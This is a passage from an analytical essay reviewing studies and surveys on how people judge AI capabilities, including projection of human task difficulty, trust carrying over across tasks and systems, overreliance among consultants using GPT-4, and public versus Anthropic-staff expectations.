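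The stranger mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more, and their trust in it 75% more. Given a choice between links to the chatbot and to a list of articles, 39% of participants who had seen the stranger mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used the chatbot. That is only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is much stronger evidence.

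Parents in both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey, whose answers users mostly found very useful. A person who answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food is probably not listening or not competent. But Dewey matches questions using a numerical measure of how similar two texts are, which can produce absurd-looking errors even though it works well for most questions.

### Do errors on easy tasks put people off?

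Earlier evidence had also suggested that people expect AI to find the same things hard. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed people 30 sentences, each labelled as describing a laptop or a jacket. Three invented classifiers each got 22 right. When the eight mistakes were on easy sentences, such as one asking for pockets and a hood, participants judged the classifier 66% accurate. They judged it 73% accurate when the mistakes were on difficult sentences, and 78% when the mistakes were on sentences that people could only guess at.

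But this probably had little to do with inferring ability. Nobody told participants which labels were wrong, and when in doubt they tended to accept the label. On sentences people could only guess at, they agreed with 67% of one classifier's labels, though only 20% were correct. So they noticed fewer mistakes. Chatbot users are often in the same position, because a wrong answer to a difficult question is harder to spot than a miscounted letter.

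In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use of an AI tool more than errors on hard ones. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams of varying complexity and learned whether each attempt had succeeded. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who bid at least a randomly drawn price paid that price and could use the tool, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought a try was worth.

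More errors clearly lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It made little difference whether the errors were on easy tasks (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents), and the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.16). A small effect is still possible, since the margin of error allows a difference of about three cents, roughly as much as two additional errors lowered bids.

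Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends partly on "alignment", or whether a tool's errors fit what users expected, and partly on "clarity", or how well users understand where it fails. People rely on a calculator, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. The diagrams came roughly in order of difficulty, so both patterns of errors were easy to see. On this account, being unable to tell when a tool will fail puts people off more than seeing it fail at easy things.

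The ability model offers another explanation. Everyone saw the same ten tasks, so a tool that failed the easy ones must have succeeded at hard ones. In the formula given earlier, these surprises cancel out exactly, so only the number of successes matters. In the student example, a teacher who sees one success and one failure should put the chance that the student is strong at 43%, whichever task the student failed. Participants in the mathematics experiment saw a single result, so nothing offset an easy failure. People could therefore project human difficulty in both experiments and still bid about the same for the two tools.

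Bids also measure something different from beliefs. Participants who had seen errors on easy tasks did become significantly more pessimistic about AI's usefulness, as measured by a questionnaire, than those who had seen errors on hard tasks. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after seeing five errors on easy tasks than after seeing five on hard tasks. Showing some participants only easy tasks and others only hard ones, with the same number of errors, would help separate these explanations.

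### What depends on GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't present its results as typical of AI. They found that people predict an AI system's performance from how hard the tasks are for humans, and this finding about predictions doesn't depend on how GPT-3.5 scored. It may depend on the date, though, because only about a quarter of the participants who made predictions about ChatGPT in late 2023 had ever used AI, and people with more experience may predict differently.

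Whether people's predictions were wrong depends on the model. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same questions to GPT-4 and to Google's Bard. GPT-4 got about 95% right, which left few failures to predict. Bard's success rate fell by about 0.3 points for each extra point of human difficulty, almost exactly the drop participants predicted for ChatGPT. If they had been predicting Bard's performance, they would have been too optimistic overall but about right on how much its success rate fell as questions got harder for humans.

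More recent studies also find that how closely AI difficulty tracks human difficulty varies with the task and the model. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the share of models that solved each of 160 reasoning problems correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately confusing code. Models trained to reason step by step tended to fail where people did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while the other models showed almost no correlation. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which used exam questions with error rates from a nationwide group of students, found that the match between human and AI difficulty depended on the model family and its capability.

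Other results still support the earlier view that what is hard for AI differs from what is hard for people. The 23 models in *Artificial Effort* (2026) averaged 100% on addition but did poorly at counting zeros in an image, which people find undemanding. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reported that leading models of the time solved well-known puzzles but often failed versions that the researchers had made trivial, apparently because the models had memorized the originals. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that as models reason better, human difficulty predicts less well which problems they will fail. Someone who uses human difficulty to predict a current model's performance may therefore be roughly right about one set of tasks and badly wrong about another.

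### When workers overestimate AI

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) work out the losses that mistaken beliefs could cause when workers have to check an AI system's output. One of their examples is a practitioner who sees strong benchmark results and expects the same gains on untested tasks.

In their model, a worker has C hours and needs t₀ hours to set up each project. The AI then attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs). Here s is the system's scale, such as its size and computing power, and α is how much scale helps with this kind of work. The worker spends t hours checking each project, and corrects a wrong output with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is

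(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C ÷ (t + t₀)

More checking makes each project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s but has to guess α, and chooses the checking time that would be best if the guess were right. With 100 hours and one hour of setup per project, the formula gives these results:

| AI's actual success rate | Rate the worker believes | Hours of checking per project | Projects attempted | Successful projects |
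|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 | 47 | 31.8 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.81 | 55 | 35.6 |
| 20% | 0% | 1.15 | 47 | 34.7 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 88% | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |

A worker who thinks the AI is useless loses less than one successful project compared with a worker who knows how often it succeeds. A worker who thinks it succeeds half the time stops checking and ends up with far fewer successes than they would have had without AI.

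In both of the last two rows, the worker's guess for α is about three times too high. If that error persists as the AI improves from useless to 20% reliable, the number of successes rises slightly at first and then falls from about 32 to 20. This is the scaling paradox, in which a better AI system makes the worker and the AI together do worse. Further improvement eventually makes up for the missing checks. With underestimation, a better system never reduces the number of successes.

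Qi and Wang derive these results mathematically and don't test them on workers. A real worker whose unchecked projects kept failing would probably start checking again. Qi and Wang respond to this objection that people get incomplete feedback, that performance varies between tasks, and that new systems arrive before users have learned the limits of the old ones.

Overestimation costs an employer even more if it pays for the AI on every project, because workers who skip checking attempt more projects. Mild underestimation can raise the employer's profit, since skeptical workers attempt fewer projects and check each one more carefully. In Qi and Wang's calculations, training that corrects overestimation always benefits the employer, but training that corrects mild underestimation can lose it money.

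## Experiments on whether trust carries over from one subject to another

Human projection is about which tasks people expect to be hard for AI. A separate question is whether a headline success in one subject makes people trust the same system more in another. Someone who reads that a chatbot solved a famous geometry problem might rely on it more for tax advice, or might see no connection.

### What people infer from one answer

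Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured what they call the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f). It is the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly, after seeing how f answered a different question, x′. Subtracting the person's earlier estimate, b(x | f), gives the change in belief:

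Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Participants in an online survey estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and estimated again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

The pilot survey paired questions at random, and for most pairs, people didn't change their estimates at all. This was the main surprise, and it doesn't fit the common view that people see one clever answer and conclude that AI can do anything.

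The researchers looked for pairs that would change people's estimates, because unchanged estimates reveal little about how people generalize. After each of seven stages, they retrained a model to predict which pairs would cause a change, and the next stage mostly used the pairs predicted to do so. The 18,972 judgments they collected therefore include many more changes than random pairs would have produced. They drew two-thirds of a final test set of 492 pairs from the 1% that looked most likely to change estimates, but only 43% of the 492 pairs changed most participants' estimates.

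People seem to generalize in similar ways, because their judgments can be partly predicted. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the judgments. When given one pair of questions that had changed beliefs and one that hadn't, it identified the pair that had 81% of the time. Predictions based only on whether the earlier answer was right would be correct 60% of the time, and also using whether both questions came from the same task would raise that to 69%. BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would change beliefs about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change beliefs about arithmetic.

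Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average chance of 0.46 that people's expectations would change after a wrong answer, and 0.32 after a right one. These are a model's predictions, and they count any change, however small. But they suggest that a failure in one subject is more likely than a success to affect what people expect in another.

### How a model that knows more can fail more often

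Vafa and colleagues point out that people's generalizations can make a better model worse in use. Their example has two models that can both do arithmetic, one of which can also do some calculus. With invented numbers, it looks like this:

| Questions the user has | Number | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | All right | All right |
| Single-variable calculus | 50 | All wrong | All wrong |
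| Multivariable calculus | 50 | All wrong | All right |

The user tries Model 1, discovers that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it only the 100 arithmetic questions. It makes no mistakes. Then the user sees Model 2 solve a problem in multivariable calculus, which students learn after single-variable calculus. The user assumes it can do all of mathematics and gives it all 200 questions. Model 2 gets 50 wrong, so its error rate in use is 25%, compared with zero for Model 1, even though it can answer every question that Model 1 can.

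Whether the user is worse off depends on how bad a mistake is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses α points, and a question the user doesn't give the model scores zero. Model 1 scores 100 and Model 2 scores 150 − 50α, so Model 2 is the better choice if α is below 1. If α is 9, Model 2 scores −300. With that penalty, the user should give a model only questions it has at least a 90% chance of getting right, since the break-even chance is α ÷ (1 + α).

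The researchers tested eight real models for this problem in a simulation with 500 pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. A model's score rises with confidence in answers that turn out right and with doubt about answers that turn out wrong, with doubt counting α times as much. When the break-even chance of a correct answer was 50%, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When it was 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

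This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a gap of 0.013 in a sample of 500 pairs may well be chance. The researchers also divide each score by the highest the model could have earned. When mistakes count very heavily, the resulting score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers a model gets wrong, and the model gets no credit for being wrong less often. GPT-4 came last because people's predicted confidence in its wrong answers was a point or two higher than in Alpaca's. It could still have done less harm overall by making fewer mistakes. The calculus example proves that a better model can do worse in use, but the simulation is weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

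In some cases, however, people were clearly misled. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a soccer player would have after some swaps, then failed a nearly identical question. People who had seen it get the first question right had become more confident that it would get the second right.

### From one task to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 participants much more experience with a single AI assistant. They could use it to spot grammatical errors, plan a day trip and answer questions about pictures, with ten trials of each task. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did the tasks in random order. In each of the 7,200 trials, they chose whether to answer themselves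 or delegate to the AI, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

People's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy carried over substantially from one task to the next. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate that was, on average, 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. Two people who put the AI's accuracy at 80% and 40% after the grammar task would therefore start the trip-planning task with estimates 12 to 17 points apart. This affected their behavior, because people who thought the AI was more accurate delegated to it more often.

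Some of the carry-over may come from temperament. Participants began tasks about 8 points more optimistic for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, and more trusting people will tend to give high estimates for every task. The main analysis partly adjusts for differences between people, which may be why its figure is lower. But temperament can't explain all of the carry-over, because the order of the tasks was random and the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted starting beliefs on the next in an analysis that left out participants' own estimates.

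### Why one study found little generalization and the other found more

The two results look inconsistent, but they may simply reflect how much people had seen. Biswas and colleagues compared their participants with someone who follows Bayes' rule, for whom each answer changes the estimate by

(result − current belief) ÷ (n₀ + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of answers seen so far. The strength of the person's initial belief is n₀, expressed as an equivalent number of answers already seen.

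By this formula, someone who starts at 60% with an n₀ of 10 should lower the estimate by 5.5 points after a wrong first answer and raise it by 3.6 after a right one. Participants moved only about half as far as the formula required, which in this example would be 2.7 and 1.8 points. If three-tenths of that carries over to another subject, beliefs there should change by 0.8 points after a wrong answer and 0.5 after a right one. Most people asked for a number between 0 and 100 would not bother to make so small a change. Participants in both studies could therefore be reasoning in the same way, because small changes that go unreported after one answer could add up to a noticeable change after ten. The same arithmetic may explain why wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones, since people who expect a system to succeed learn more when it fails.

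Other differences between the studies could also matter. One was about an unnamed model and a single question, while the other was about a familiar assistant for which participants had just given a number that they may still have had in mind. Neither tested a headline result, which is a single piece of evidence but much more striking than an answer in a survey.

### Is carry-over a mistake?

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as a bias because they assume that a rational person would start afresh with each task. This assumption is hard to accept when the same system does all three tasks. A person who has just watched an assistant fail at grammar seven times out of ten has learned something about the assistant in general, as well as about its grammar.

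If accuracy on two tasks varies equally widely across AI assistants, with a correlation of r, then people who raise their estimate for one task by 10 points should raise their estimate for the other by 10 × r points. Participants raised theirs by 3 to 4 points for every 10, which would be about right if r were between 0.3 and 0.4. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, which would justify nearly 7 points, so by that standard participants carried over too little.

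The standard is rough because Epoch AI's figure is for ranks and comes from models that differ greatly in strength. This year's leading assistants differ less, so among them, success on one task may reveal less about success on another. Still, the experiment can't show that people overgeneralized, because participants had no way of knowing that its scripted accuracies made the grammar task a misleading guide to the picture questions. A better test would vary how closely the AI's accuracy on one task tracked its accuracy on others, and check whether people carried over more trust when they had reason to.

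Slow learning is a more definite problem because it makes a wrong starting belief last. Someone who begins the grammar task expecting 70% accuracy, with an n₀ of 10, should lower that estimate to 50% after seeing the AI get three answers out of ten right. A person who adjusts half as much will still expect 60%, which is twice the AI's real accuracy.

### Failures that spread to other systems

People also judge AI systems by the failures of other AI systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and found that people generalize an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalize a person's failure to other people. They call this algorithmic transference.

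In one study, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, and the second group rated a person doing that job. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. Two similar studies also found gaps of about half a point, one of them among people who had trained or worked in technology.

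Everyone in these three studies read about a failure, so participants may have expected more mistakes from algorithms than from people all along. A fourth study dealt with this by telling everyone that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate, and the gap was slightly larger, at 0.7 points. Participants in that study thought the algorithms doing this work were more alike than the people doing it, which statistically accounted for most of the gap. In a further study, the gap disappeared when the article said the algorithms had little in common.

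Longoni and colleagues argue that government systems are probably not similar, because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. People who don't know this may be making a reasonable mistake when they assume that algorithms are alike, since two copies of a program share every flaw, unlike two clerks.

All of these participants judged a different system doing much the same job. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied whether an algorithm's failure also affects how people judge unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly were less willing to use others, across several kinds of prediction task. Biswas and colleagues also report a similar pattern for moral judgments in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), where one AI's harmful behavior lowered people's opinion of AI systems in general more than one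 person's harmful behavior lowered their opinion of people in general.

The studies of transference looked only at failures, so they don't show that good news about one system affects opinions of other systems as much as bad news does. The effect may also fade as AI becomes ordinary. In two studies with 1,199 people, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, 2025) found that the tendency to judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than a person's shrank or vanished when the algorithm was the usual choice for the job.

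People may also bring beliefs about one AI product to another. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot for the first time and found that they relied on their existing beliefs about other chatbots and search engines. The researchers also describe earlier work on a "general intelligence bias", in which people treat AI agents as a single intelligence even after seeing evidence against it. People whose first experiences had exposed a system's weaknesses were the exception, and they later underestimated it.

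### Displayed reasoning and the fallacy of composition

Many chatbots now show users a chain of thought, the text a model generates before it answers, or a summary of it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this encourages people to generalize too far. The text often reads like a person thinking aloud, considering one idea and then revising it, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

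In their account, people don't rely on a system just because they see it as a thinker. They see other people as thinkers too, but wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. Users also have to believe that the system knows better than they do, which they can come to believe from computers' reputation for precision and from claims that AI outperforms experts. They may then attribute a narrow success to a general capacity, such as reasoning, and expect that capacity to work on other tasks.

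Lack and colleagues call this the fallacy of composition, which they define as concluding that an AI is broadly competent at tasks requiring untested abilities because it performs well on a narrow task. For example, a hospital might assume that a model good at finding pneumonia on chest scans is good at diagnosis generally, when it may fail on rarer diseases or on patients from a different population.

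The example works because a model trained on chest scans has had little chance to learn anything else. But "fallacy" is too strong a word for a general-purpose model. Success on one task is some evidence that such a model will succeed on others, and the mistake is treating that evidence as enough.

The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no new experiment. Researchers could test the argument by giving two groups the same answers from a model, showing only one group the reasoning, and asking both what the model could do in another subject. Dreyfuss and Raux found that fewer people ended up using an AI for everything when it looked less human, which gives the argument some indirect support.

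The evidence is less encouraging for one of the paper's remedies, teaching people more about how AI works. Longoni and colleagues gave participants a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those who scored well generalized failures just as much as the rest. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy began each task with slightly higher expectations of the AI. Teaching people about the specific mistake might work better than teaching them about AI in general, but neither study tested this.

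### Consultants and GPT-4

The best-known demonstration that misplaced reliance on AI can harm people's work dates from 2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a large management consulting firm. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts.

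About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, including market analysis and a press release. GPT-4 was good at this kind of work, and consultants who used it completed 12% more of the steps, worked about 25% faster, and produced answers that graders rated about 32% higher.

The other participants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the correct answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

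| | Correct recommendation | Average time | Graders' rating of the argument, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting guide | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The graders didn't know which brand was right, and rated only how clear, coherent and persuasive the recommendations were. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those who had used GPT-4 wrote better-rated recommendations, so a manager reading them would have had little warning that the choice was wrong. The prompting guide seems to have made mistakes more common, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

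The researchers designed the brand task to be hard for GPT-4 and tested it beforehand to make sure, so the results don't show how often consultants would meet such a task in their normal work. The experiment also used the spring 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may well find the details in the interviews.

The experiment also didn't test whether trust carries over, since no consultant did both kinds of task. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which looks back at the study, attributes the errors to over-reliance, with consultants trusting GPT-4's analysis and following it to the wrong conclusion. That is plausible, but a wrong recommendation doesn't show what a consultant believed about GPT-4, or whether the belief came from its success at another task.

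People can also rely on AI too much without overestimating it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show mathematically that a worker with accurate beliefs may still delegate more than an employer would like, because it is the worker who has to make the effort of doing or checking the work. In one example, the worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure −6. If the effort of doing the task by hand is worth −2, the worker gains 2.5 on average by doing it and 3.1 by delegating it without checking. A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors has little reason to check, and so will delegate. The employer, for whom success is worth 14 and failure −12, would get 6.9 on average from the worker's own attempt but only 4.9 from the AI's.

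The consultants had some reason to be careful, since the top fifth earned a favorable mention to their supervisors and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted toward their bonus. But those who used GPT-4 also finished sooner, which could equally mean that they were saving effort or that they trusted it too much. Asking consultants how likely they thought GPT-4 was to be right, before they submitted their recommendations, would help distinguish these explanations.

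## Surveys of what the public and AI specialists think AI can do

Researchers choose what participants in an experiment see of an AI system, so surveys are the main way to find out what people already believe from the news, advertisements, colleagues and their own use of AI. But most survey questions about AI concern whether people like it, fear it or expect it to change society. Someone can dread AI because it seems so capable, or be enthusiastic about a product that barely works, so the answers are a poor measure of how capable people think AI is.

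### How good people think AI is now

Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in the first round of its Public Record. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey online in November and December 2025. Participants rated how well an AI tool could perform each of 14 workplace tasks today. They rated AI highest on research, where 75% said it was as good as humans or better, and lowest on service and support, where 44% did.

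These percentages are shares of people and don't measure how good people think AI is. The 75% could include many who think AI only just matches a human researcher. The other 56% did not necessarily think AI was worse at service and support, because Anthropic included people who answered "don't know" in the total.

Still, the gap between the two tasks means that at least 31% of participants put AI level with humans on research but not on service and support. Someone who fully projected human difficulty onto AI would never do this, because in Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model, whichever has more ability, humans or AI, does better at every task. So a large share of the public seems to think that AI has its own strengths and weaknesses, at least when a pollster asks about tasks one by one.

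It is much harder to establish whether the ratings are accurate. A fair check would give the same assignments to employees and to the AI tools of late 2025, and have graders mark the results without knowing whose they were. It would also need to specify the assignments, because "research" could mean finding a supplier's phone number or designing a clinical trial. An AI tool might beat most people at finding the number but do worse than a specialist at designing the trial. In the consulting experiment with GPT-4, the AI improved people's work on a new shoe but made their choice of brand worse, and both projects involved what many people would call research. Without a narrower question, no measured score could show whether 75% of Americans are right.

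People's ratings of AI's abilities may also partly reflect how they feel about it. Anthropic asked people how much AI involvement they would want in each task in their own job, and willingness was higher for tasks at which they rated AI more capable. People may accept help from a tool they think is good, but those who don't want a chatbot handling complaints may also be reluctant to admit that it could do so well. Willingness did not always match perceived ability, though. Nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work even for research and data analysis, which were among the tasks at which people rated AI most capable.

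### Hopes, fears and job forecasts

Anthropic's survey also asked about hopes and fears, which are different from beliefs about what AI can do. 48% of participants put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, but they may not think it likely. 64% worried about AI displacing jobs, including 54% of people who use AI at work every day and 70% of those who don't use it at all. Anthropic suggests that regular users may have learned to work alongside AI or may have seen its limitations. If the second explanation is right, non-users worry more because they think AI is more capable, but we can't determine that from a question about worry.

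The wording of such questions can change the results a great deal. Anthropic found that 52% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about misinformation from AI. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at the Pew Research Center reported that 66% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Pew's figure was higher even though it excluded people who were only somewhat concerned. Attitudes may have changed in the year between the surveys, but the questions also differed. Anthropic had participants first pick their concerns from a list of 20 harms, and people tend to skip items on a long list.

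The Pew researchers surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. They found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and note that the experts' answers represent only those who responded. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

Pew's questions about jobs come closer to measuring what people think AI can do. About three-quarters of both the experts and the public thought AI would mean fewer jobs for cashiers. But 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors.

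People may have answered this way because they were thinking of chatbots. When Pew later asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% mentioned chatbots, far more than gave any other answer. Someone who pictures AI as a program that writes and talks might expect it to threaten teachers' jobs and overlook truck drivers' jobs. But people's job forecasts depend on more than what they think AI can do. A person could believe that AI will drive trucks well and still expect the law to require a driver, or expect cheaper transport to create more work for drivers.

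### What Anthropic's staff expect

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults, surveyed by the polling firm Morning Consult in August 2026, and to 1,334 employees from all departments of the AI developer Anthropic. Participants indicated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not any company would use AI for the task.

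This is a better question than one about "humans" in general, since it specifies whom AI has to match. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), the public and the staff had similar views of what AI can do now. They disagreed about the future, and about how much time AI saves:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
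| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 (US workers only) | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (US workers only) | 28% | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (US adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

The agreement between the public and people who work on AI about its present abilities is evidence against the idea that headline results lead the public to greatly overestimate AI. If they did, the public should rate today's systems much more highly than the people who work on them do. The evidence isn't conclusive, because those who work on AI could be overestimating it too, and individuals can be badly wrong even when the two groups' totals are similar. If half the public greatly overestimated AI and half greatly underestimated it, the percentages could be the same as for a well-informed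 public.

The last row of the table suggests that the agreement is limited. Two people can both think that AI writes a report as well as a professional, but one may spend an hour correcting the draft while the other sends it off. The staff have different tools and jobs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Much of the staff's work is also work that computers can at least attempt, such as writing code and processing contracts.

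This makes the difference between 28% and 75% hard to interpret. A software engineer and a roofer could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still answer differently, because each is describing a different job. To separate beliefs about AI from differences between jobs, pollsters could ask both groups about the same occupations, or compare Anthropic's engineers with engineers elsewhere.

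The 39% also needs some care because, as Park notes, it excludes US adults who answered "don't know". Between 12% and 21% gave that answer, depending on the question, so those who expected a Nobel-level discovery would be between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. The staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know". Uncertain employees may therefore have been more likely to pick a date than equally uncertain members of the public, which would widen the gap somewhat.

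Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this relationship was very similar among the staff and the public. So the two groups seem to reason in much the same way about what capable AI would do to jobs, but start from different beliefs about how capable it will be.

The researchers then put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. These figures depend on the model as well as the answers, and nobody in the survey had to forecast growth. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference, so disagreement about whether AI speeds up ordinary tasks matters more for the economy than disagreement about great discoveries.

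Anthropic has an interest in the results of both surveys because it sells AI systems and benefits when people expect them to become much more powerful. Its announcement of the Public Record also promotes its policy proposals. Its employees chose to work at an AI company, so they are probably more optimistic about AI than specialists elsewhere, though they may also know more because they work with the technology every day. Outside polling firms surveyed the public, and Anthropic published some unflattering results, including that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI. The greater risk of bias is probably in which questions were asked and which findings were emphasized.

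### A great discovery and an ordinary job

Far more people expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery (39%) than expect it to do 80% of their own job (5%). If both figures came from the same group of people, at least 34% of the group would expect the discovery without expecting AI to do that much of their job. That is nearly nine in ten of those who expect the discovery.

This doesn't look like people concluding from one brilliant success that AI can do anything. A Nobel-level discovery is about as hard as a task can be for humans, so someone who judged AI as they would a student, with a single level of ability, should expect a system that could make one to handle invoices too.

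That reasoning is flawed because a discovery requires only one success, possibly after thousands of failed attempts, while an employee has to get most things right every day. Jobs also include work that has little to do with intelligence. Unless robots improve as well, a hospital porter who spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week moving patients and equipment could expect AI to be smarter than every living scientist and still reasonably answer 25%.

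Another possible explanation is that people know their own jobs in detail and other people's only in outline. A teacher knows that the job includes dealing with children who won't speak and parents who call in the evening. Most people know much less about how a scientist spends the week, so they may see a discovery as a single act of cleverness, which they have heard AI is good at. If this explanation is right, people should expect AI to take over more of someone else's job than the person doing it expects. Researchers could test this by asking teachers and nurses how much of both jobs they expect AI to take over.

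The gap between 39% and 5% also can't show whether people infer one thing from the other, just as the gap between a model's law and counting scores couldn't show whether the two were correlated. A belief in AI scientists could raise people's estimate of how much of their job AI will do from 10% to 30%, and most of them could still reject the idea that AI will do their job. To detect that effect, researchers would need to compare people who expect a discovery with similar people who don't, and see how their answers about their own jobs differ.

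### Which abilities people think require feelings

People's ideas about which abilities go together can also depend on what they think a task requires. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. Their paper, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, defines subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, which covers both perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. A majority of the AI researchers didn't think it necessary for any of the listed tasks.

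This belief limits how far good news about AI should spread. If a task requires subjective experience, the chance that AI can do it can't be higher than the chance that AI has subjective experience:

P(AI can do the task) ≤ P(AI has subjective experience)

The public's median estimate of the chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 was 5%. Someone who gave that answer and also thought therapists need subjective experience should have put the chance that AI could match a human therapist at no more than 5%. An excellent score on a counselling exam would hardly change that person's mind unless they also concluded from it that the AI could feel. AI researchers' median estimate was lower, at 1%, but most of them could still believe without contradiction that AI would make a good therapist.

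The same belief could cause the opposite mistake. Someone who is sure that therapy requires feelings, and who finds a chatbot's advice as helpful as a therapist's, might conclude that the chatbot has feelings. Dreksler and colleagues didn't test whether people reason this way, and they surveyed people before today's much more capable chatbots existed.

### How well people know what they know

Many people probably base their opinion of AI's research skills largely on what others have told them, which gives headline results more room to influence them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that 51% of Americans don't use chatbots. A few months earlier, 75% of participants in Anthropic's survey had rated AI as good as humans or better at research. If the two surveys had covered the same people, at least 26% would have been non-users who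 gave AI that rating. The true figure could differ because Anthropic's survey included teenagers and covered only internet users. People who don't use chatbots may also still read AI summaries in search engines.

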